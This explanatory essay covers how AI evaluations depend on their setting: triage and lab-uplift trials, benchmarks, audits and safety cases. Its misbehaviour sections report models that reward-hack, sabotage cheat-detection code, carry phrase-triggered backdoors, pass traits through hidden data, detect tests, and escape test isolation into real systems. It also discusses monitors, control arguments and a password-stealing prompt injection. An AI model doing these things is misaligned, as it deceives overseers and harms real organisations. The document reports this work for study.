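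Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of this came from the test itself. They first wrote their own version of an asthma emergency and changed only the form of the answer. When the models had to pick a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in all 25 attempts when asked to answer in their own words. Two of Anthropic's Claude models got every attempt right in both formats.

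It would be easy to conclude that exam formats make models look worse than they are. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on the original study's 60 cases, the result went the other way:

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
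| As a patient might write | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varies by no more than six points, but the error rate for emergencies triples from the first row to the second. An average over 60 cases can hide this because only four of them are clear emergencies. Similarly, an operational profile made up mostly of routine inputs hides failures on rare ones.

Every free-text answer scored as too low had told the patient to see someone the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers put these answers under C, "within 24–48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further sign appeared, which is reasonable in a conversation but hard to mark as right or wrong when the conversation stops after one message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in what the models recommended from a change in how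 people or programs scored it. The sample of four emergencies is also very small.

Their results show that a headline error rate can depend heavily on the answer format. This is a particular problem for a general rating, because an evaluator can't remove the format's influence by choosing a "natural" one. The natural format improved performance on one case and worsened it across the others. The results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and the researchers didn't test it.

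### When patients do the asking

A language model following written rules produced the patients' messages in that study, with a doctor checking them, but real people leave things out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, then named conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

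Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

Alone, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The gap was much wider for naming a relevant condition, and the transcripts show where the information went missing:

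| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Answer from a model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Conversation between a participant and a model | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from participants giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the important facts, and more came out later in only seven of those. A larger part of the loss came afterwards, since participants failed to name a relevant condition after at least half of the conversations that had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants had trouble telling which. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for people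 in the control group than for people with a model.

Sometimes the model was at fault. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Questions from medical licensing exams did not. On some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their performance on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it.

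A complete written case also spares a doctor much of the usual work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first complaint and a well-formed medical question the "preformulation gap". It cites an old study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and hearing the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Doctors train for years to draw out that history, but participants in the Oxford trial mostly had to volunteer it to the models.

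The trial has limits. The participants weren't ill or frightened, and received £2.25 each. The trial ran in late 2024, so all three models are old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but they don't necessarily give better advice. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT and found no overall improvement over time. The most accurate version, o1-mini, was right in 74% of assessments.

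### Beginners in a laboratory

A low score with real users is a problem for a medical adviser, but reassuring if the users might be trying to make a weapon. AI companies mostly use written questions to test whether their models could help beginners produce dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put beginners in a real laboratory instead.

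One study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models of mid-2025. The models had their biological safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

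Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with intermediate steps. People who had them were ahead at 21 of 22 and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the second task. Handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

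Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show much. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 40.4% of the group with models to finish and 18.8% of the others. The actual success rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small harm, no effect and a substantial benefit.

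Beginners did far better with models when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biological problems as those with only the internet. Beginners with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. As in the Oxford trial, the models working alone often did better than the people using them. Laboratory work is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two biology studies, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the studies had different beginners and different tasks.

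### What a test of the model alone can still show

These trials don't show that testing a model alone is pointless. All three models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases, so there was no poor model to compare them with. A model that knew little medicine might well have left its users worse off. Hong and colleagues likewise gave everyone in one group the strongest models available, so they couldn't find out whether weaker ones would have helped less.

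Testing the models without people also let Bean and colleagues tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge or failed to convey it, which they couldn't have learned from the participants' final answers alone. Fixing a lack of knowledge would take a better model, but fixing the communication might take only a better harness, such as one that makes the model ask a list of questions before it gives any advice.

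When a model is tested without users, bad results are often easier to apply to real use than good ones. When Kopka and colleagues find that a model misjudges a quarter or more of fully described cases, a hospital has reason to worry about patients who describe their symptoms less fully. A score of 95% doesn't show that the model will work well for patients, because they may not get such accurate answers when they use it themselves.

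For dangerous uses, it is little reassurance that users tend to get less from a model than it can do. A regulator has to consider the few people who would be good at getting help from a model, even though most beginners in the laboratory may have been bad at it, and the software that someone could write to make it easier. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A test of the model alone, with a harness that gets the most out of it, comes closer to the worst case than a trial with average users.

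### Misbehaviour that spreads

In these trials, the setting changed how much of the models' knowledge reached the result. A general rating of how a model *behaves* requires a disposition that persists across settings. There is some striking evidence that models have such dispositions.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it recommended dangerous activities to someone who was bored and argued that AI should rule over humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to show the effect, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

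Training models on bad code affected more than the code they wrote, which suggests that they don't learn separate habits for separate kinds of task. Other researchers have since found the same effect with other models and subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced it with risky financial advice and with answers that readers of a chemistry forum had voted down. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests on 12 models with both insecure code and bad medical advice. The effect was consistent in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. On tests of truthfulness, ten of the 12 also reacted alike to both kinds of training, although with so few models this could be chance.

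Another experiment suggests even more strongly that the trait belongs to the model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then had it write only lists of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They found that training another model on the remaining numbers could make that model misbehave too, although a reader checking the lists would have found nothing wrong with them.

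Harmful fine-tuning can affect a model's answers unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues scored answers for harmlessness and found that a fine-tuned model's average could be as low as 73 on one question and as high as 99 on another. They could partly predict which questions would later draw harmful answers by looking at the model's internal activity before the harmful training, so the unevenness isn't just noise. An evaluator who asked only the second question would have missed the problem.

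Betley and colleagues also showed that a model's harmful disposition can stay completely hidden in some settings. They trained one version of the model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave harmful answers to other questions when they contained the phrase, and seemed normal otherwise. They trained another version on the same insecure code, but the users in the training examples asked for it to teach a class about security. That version didn't become generally harmful, so the effect of training on the code depended on the stated reason for writing it.

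"Disposition" may also suggest more consistency than these models have. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 questions that a model should answer consistently, and asked each one repeatedly. Narrowly fine-tuned models did badly, and some gave conflicting accounts of who they were. Graham and colleagues suspect that we can learn only so much from such models about how a consistently ill-behaved model would act. A tendency to give harmful answers 20% of the time is still a fact about a model and worth measuring, but it isn't a character that lets us predict what the model will do next.

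### Well behaved in conversation only

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a case in which misbehaviour spread widely but good behaviour didn't. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to get a high mark in training, much as GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked.

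The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software about 12% of the time.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in chat-like conversations. The model then behaved well on tests that resembled those conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained on *agentic* tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a file system. Anyone who had tested it only in conversation would have thought the safety training had worked.

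This model had unusual training designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how ordinary products behave. But later work has found a similar gap in models without such training. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares how five models responded to unsafe requests when they could only write and when they could also use tools. Across 2,304 prompts, a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to what it did with tools. In the worst case, the gap reached 66% of the requests refused in chat.

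The researchers also measured the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal made an unsafe action more likely. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the models, usually by stopping the model from acting at all rather than by making it act safely. The weaker signal suggests that a general disposition to refuse weakens when the models use tools, but the models also seem to be missing something about safe action that refusing in chat doesn't supply.

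The best such experiments change only one thing. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gives a model the same prompts and safety rules about transferring money, with and without a tool that makes the transfer. If the model breaks the rules only when it has the tool, the researchers can't attribute this to a misunderstanding of the rules. However, keeping everything else the same limits the result to a single financial task.

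Anthropic's researchers found that more varied safety training reduced the problem. A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It cheated just as much, but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. As with the security class, the context during training affected how the model behaved in other settings. Evaluators who knew how a developer had trained a model would therefore have a better idea of where to look for problems.

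Models can also detect when they are in a test, as METR observed in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. If they then behave differently, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Laboratory experiments can show that a setting might matter, but learning whether it does in practice requires checking a product where people use it. One well-known check examined a much simpler kind of AI than a language model. Epic, whose software keeps the medical records of many US hospitals, offered them a formula that searches each patient's record for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic had developed it with records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

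In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a study of how Epic's sepsis prediction model had performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. One common measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random scoring would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

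At the hospital's chosen alarm level, the formula raised an alarm for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The formula missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, about two-thirds.

Epic objected that a hospital has to adjust the formula before using it, and that the study hadn't allowed for this. The objection is fair, but it implies that the figures Epic had given customers didn't describe how the product would perform without adjustment. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied partly on what doctors later recorded and treated, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Some of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from the definitions and some from the patients, but the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

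A later Michigan study found that the formula seemed quite accurate when counting scores from a patient's whole stay. When counting only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, it did about as well as chance. The formula used doctors' orders as part of its input, so its scores may have reflected suspicions the doctors already had. An alarm like that could perform very well on hospital records without helping anyone treat patients.

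Conditions also changed while the formula stayed the same. In the first weeks of the covid pandemic, daily sepsis alarms at 24 US hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and Michigan turned its alarms off. Many covid patients had fevers and fast breathing without the kind of sepsis the formula was meant to find.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that defined the onset of sepsis differently, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. The 2021 figures don't apply to that version. But by recommending local training, Epic accepted that a result from three health systems may not hold in a fourth, as opponents of general ratings argue.

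### Tests that weren't sealed off

People who evaluate AI models also make assumptions about the test environment. To find out whether a model can break into computers, they usually build imitation targets on a network with no outside connection. They assume that nothing the model does there can affect a real machine, and the test is safe only if that is true.

In 2026, that assumption failed several times. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

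An attack that would earn full marks in a test against a simulated target does harm if the target is real, even though the model may be doing the same thing in both cases. As with the aircraft at Warsaw, correctly understanding what the machine does isn't enough if somebody is wrong about its surroundings.

Checking that a test network is isolated is partly ordinary engineering. Before a test begins, someone can try to send a message from the network to the outside, which requires no knowledge of the model. But whether the network is secure enough also depends on the model, because one that is good at breaking into computers may find a way out that this check missed. Evaluators who make a model more capable by giving it a better harness therefore have to check the isolation again, even if nobody has changed the network.

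## How AI systems are rated and audited

An AI model can do well with one harness and badly with another, and it can refuse harmful requests in conversation but act on them when it has tools. Anyone rating AI therefore has to decide whether to rate the model alone, the finished product a hospital or bank uses, or the company that trained the model. Governments and auditors have created schemes for all three.

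### The model or the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to harmful web pages. Such an email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link. The harm lies in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

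Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also say that studying models makes sense when the danger is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed sexual images made without a person's consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented.

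The phishing example shows only that a model can't determine whether a request is harmful when that depends on information it doesn't have, so assessors may still be able to learn something general about a model. Cullen O'Keefe made a modest version of this argument in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), saying that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide where to put them.

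A general-purpose model also has no single intended use to assess. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. For example, a hospital testing a triage assistant has no reason to check whether it can break into computers. If every company tests only its own use, perhaps none of them will look for such abilities.

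The case for assessing the model is even stronger when its developer publishes the *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then download and run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can't take published weights back or see what people do with them. Users can remove the model's safeguards with further training, and even training on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues agree that a new deployment can change a model's risks without changing its abilities. But because the developer can't know who will deploy the model, they want stricter limits on its abilities before release. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, which publishes such models, so it isn't simply a case against openness.

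Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different conclusion in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect others to match the leading models within months, so restricting releases would gain little time. They prefer to strengthen defences elsewhere, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Better tests of models wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about what governments should do.

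Assessors can sometimes set an upper bound on what a model could do in any product. If a model can't complete an essential step of an attack even with powerful tools and its safeguards off, it shouldn't be able to in a product that gives it weaker tools. This claim covers a whole class of environments, as the proofs about seL4 do, but the evidence is weaker because the assessors have tried only some of the possible tools and prompts. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games by changing two settings, so an upper bound based on the lower score would have been wrong. Showing that a model *can* do something dangerous is easier, since one demonstration is enough.

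*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) concludes that evaluation must reflect how a system is actually deployed, because new tools or instructions can change what the system can do. According to *Safe for Whom* (2025), however, most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and answers without considering who the user is or what they want.

### What a benchmark score supports

Many general claims about models come from *benchmarks*, sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189 and a language model cut them to 522, from which 29 experts chose and examined the final 445.

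They wanted to know about *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports a claim about the ability or trait that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness:

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
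| Used statistical tests or estimated the uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for concepts that people define differently, such as "harmlessness". Using another reasonable definition can reverse the ranking of two models on a harmlessness benchmark.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without submitting them to a conference, including some they use in advertisements.

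Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. It was designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the expected one. Models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions are in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

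If a model gets 95% on such a test, a buyer can strictly conclude only that it gave the expected answer to 95% of the questions, with a particular harness and on a particular date. To conclude that it is good at school mathematics, the buyer needs to know that the questions are a fair sample and that the model hadn't seen them. A sample may look fair when it isn't. In a competition that bans calculators, for instance, organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones. The buyer would also need evidence about pupils to conclude that the model would be a good tutor. Narayanan makes the same point about bar exams in slides for the World Bank, noting that lawyers don't spend all day answering exam questions.

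Inferring how a model will behave is harder than inferring what it knows. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that a few serious lapses can change the overall judgement of whether a system is safe or ethical. A model that behaves well in 995 situations but deletes a customer's records in five others can't usefully be called 99.5% safe. Assessors therefore need evidence from many kinds of situation, including rare ones. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an international scientific report, warns that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

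### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both uses and models. Whether an AI system is "high-risk" depends largely on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider must also consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee. A system for sorting emergency patients by urgency is on the high-risk list, but an ordinary coding assistant isn't. If a company gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties.

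The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Developers must document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. For models with "systemic risk", they must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is easy to check but is a crude measure of what a model can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that limits on computing power, ability or safety scores are often incomplete or depend on context.

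The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for its high-risk list were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until August 2028. The Act has banned the uses classed as most dangerous, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and the delay doesn't affect those bans.

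Few other governments regulate the model itself. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do. This may reflect circumstances more than principle, because these jurisdictions host no leading developer and have little power over companies that train models elsewhere.

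In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it first maps the context, including the system's intended purpose, users and setting. It then measures performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, and records how far the results may fail to apply elsewhere. In early 2026, NIST also published a report on statistical methods for AI tests, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Better statistics can help estimate the second from the first, but only if the new questions resemble those in the benchmark, and a hospital can't use these statistics to establish whether its patients' questions do.

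### Assurance levels for AI companies

In January 2026, AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of leading AI developers, proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe them as follows:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
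| AAL-2 | Months or more | Some of the models' internal workings, test logs and decision records, with staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, training data and company decisions | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

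Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year.

AALs look like Orange Book classes, but each class also required certain security features. An AAL describes only how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, so in principle they could reach AAL-3 and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. In this respect, AALs are closer to the Common Criteria's assurance levels, and buyers who see a high AAL as a mark of safety would be repeating the mistake people made with EAL4.

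The two schemes also differ in how much assessors need to examine. Orange Book evaluators could concentrate on the trusted computing base, but nobody has found a comparable core in a language model. Auditors at AAL-1 mostly study the system's answers, whereas the NSA's evaluators had Windows NT's source code. Even auditors who have a model's weights can't work out its behaviour from them the way an engineer can by reading a program's code.

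Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company. They call it an *abstraction error* to draw conclusions about a company's risks from one part of it, such as a single model. For example, a company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a more powerful internal version with fewer restrictions. Thieves who steal a model's weights can also run it without the public product's protections.

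Another abstraction error is *configuration drift*, which happens when an auditor tests a model with certain instructions, filters and tools, and the company later relaxes a filter or adds a tool. The model may be the same, but the audit no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. Under this rule, the C2 rating for Windows NT would have lapsed on any machine with a working floppy drive.

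An audit of the whole company is still a general assessment, because it doesn't cover any particular customer's use. An AAL-2 audit might assure a hospital that the developer follows its own rules before releasing a model, but it wouldn't show that nurses can use the model to spot a stroke. Such audits would still be an improvement, since safety audits of organisations are not yet common, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and UL Solutions. They may know better than most what audits miss, but their organisations could also benefit if companies had to buy more audits.

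### Certificates for products and organisations

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three schemes for assessing AI on 14 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, one of them tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and programs that summarise documents. Assessors can measure whether the answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts. They test the application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, so the result reflects the customer's setup as well as the model. This avoids much of the trouble with general benchmarks, but assessors are still measuring the application's answers rather than how well people do when they use it. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, the models usually named a relevant condition when they worked alone,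 but the people using them mostly did not.

BSI's second scheme uses NIST's framework and an ISO/IEC standard on AI risk to assess how well a company manages the risks of a particular product. Companies that pass receive a certificate and may use the BSI "Mark of Trust". The certificate covers the company's risk management, but a buyer who sees the mark could easily think BSI tested the product and found it safe.

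The third scheme is for high-risk systems that identify or categorise people by physical features such as their faces, or try to recognise their emotions. Assessors follow the procedure in the AI Act, but BSI doesn't yet have the official status to issue certificates under it, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare. A customer may not notice the difference between this assessment and certification, just as British shoppers had no way of knowing that their PIN entry devices were "evaluated" but not certified.

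BSI certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. One certificate can cover many products, including some developed after the audit. The certificate is useful for choosing a supplier, but a well-run company can still sell a model that is unsuitable for a particular hospital.

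### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some people want governments to set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether AI companies meet them. Companies that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares these organisations with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. Many top-rated packages turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

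This resembles Anderson and Fuloria's criticism of the Common Criteria, but Scholl adds that buyers may not push for strict audits. A person buying a house doesn't want it to burn down. A company buying an AI model may want useful features, while other people suffer much of the damage if someone misuses the model. Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods.

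His comparison is a good argument against letting companies choose freely among competing certifiers, but a weaker one against independent audits in general. Brundage and colleagues also worry about lenient auditors. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

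California legislators have taken up SB 813, on approved verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a state register of AI auditors. A register can show whether an auditor is qualified, but it doesn't change who pays for the audit. The federal approach is looser. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

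### Safety cases for AI models

Several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have adapted the safety case to AI. In 2024, researchers at the Institute and elsewhere published a template for an inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable of causing a certain harm. If the harm is a cyberattack, for example, developers first list the ways someone could use the model in one. They then choose test tasks that represent the difficult steps and show that the model fails them even when experts try hard to make it succeed. Reviewers can object that the list is incomplete, that the tasks are harder than the real steps, or that the experts didn't try hard enough.

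A successful inability argument covers many deployments at once, so it supports a general rating better than other kinds of safety case. It no longer holds when a new model can do the tasks. The developer might then make a *control* argument, which claims that monitoring and restrictions would prevent harm even if a capable model tried to cause it. This argument holds only where someone maintains the monitoring and restrictions. The developer might instead argue that the model has no tendency to misbehave, but the evidence for this comes from behavioural tests, whose results may not apply elsewhere.

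Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that a model lacks the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the published case didn't make clear whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, memory, tools and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", but gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what, or who would supervise them. These omissions are serious because a model with long-term memory might be able to carry out plans it couldn't otherwise remember.

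*AI Safety* (2026) points out that adding monitoring to an AI agent creates a larger system, which may itself need assessing. If the monitor is another AI model, it might make mistakes or be fooled by the same trick as the agent.

### One model as a triage assistant and a coding agent

Suppose a company releases version 5.0 of a language model. A hospital uses it to help nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care, and a software firm uses it to write and test code. In this invented example, the two organisations might make these claims:

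| Part of the claim | Triage assistant | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 5.0, with the developer's safety filters on | The same |
| Harness | Asks a fixed list of questions, then suggests an urgency level | Edits code, tests it and tries again until it works |
| Users | Nurses at one emergency department, with adult patients | The firm's 30 programmers |
| Tools | Can read the patient's record | Can edit one project and run programs on an isolated machine |
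| Harm | A patient who needs immediate care has to wait | The agent changes or leaks something outside the project |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies rated too low | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Evidence | A trial with nurses that includes 299 emergencies, none rated too low | 2,995 realistic tasks without such an incident, and attempts to break out of the isolated machine |
| Expiry | After a year, or if the model, questions or type of patient changes | After six months, or if the model, tools or permissions change |

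The numbers of tests come from the formula for failure-free testing at 95% confidence. If one patient in 20 is an emergency, the hospital needs records of about 6,000 patients to find 299 emergencies. A perfect result on four emergencies, the number in the study of ChatGPT Health, would show with the same confidence only that the assistant underrates at most 53% of emergencies.

The formula can't be used to decide whether one in 100 is good enough for the hospital. Doctors might compare the assistant with nurses working alone, but the hospital may never have measured the nurses' error rate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* notes that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models, and emergency medicine is a clear example.

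The coding agent's threshold is also weak against attackers, who could hide an instruction to send out passwords in a file that the agent reads. However rare such files are in ordinary work, an attacker can keep placing them where the agent will find them. The firm therefore relies mainly on isolation and keeps passwords off the machine.

Each organisation can use some of the other's evidence, and some evidence about the model in general:

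| Evidence | Does it carry over? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer confirms which version is running | Yes | Both need to know that earlier tests were of the same model |
| With safety filters off, the model couldn't help build a virus | Mostly | It applies to both if neither has better tools than the testers had |
| The developer passed an audit of how it releases models | Partly | It covers the developer, but not changes the hospital or firm makes |
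| The model refuses harmful requests in conversation | Weakly for the coding agent | Models that refuse in conversation may still act with tools |
| The model sometimes invents missing facts | As a warning | It might invent a symptom or a piece of code, so both should test for this |
| Nurses use the assistant correctly | No | Programmers give it different work and check it differently |
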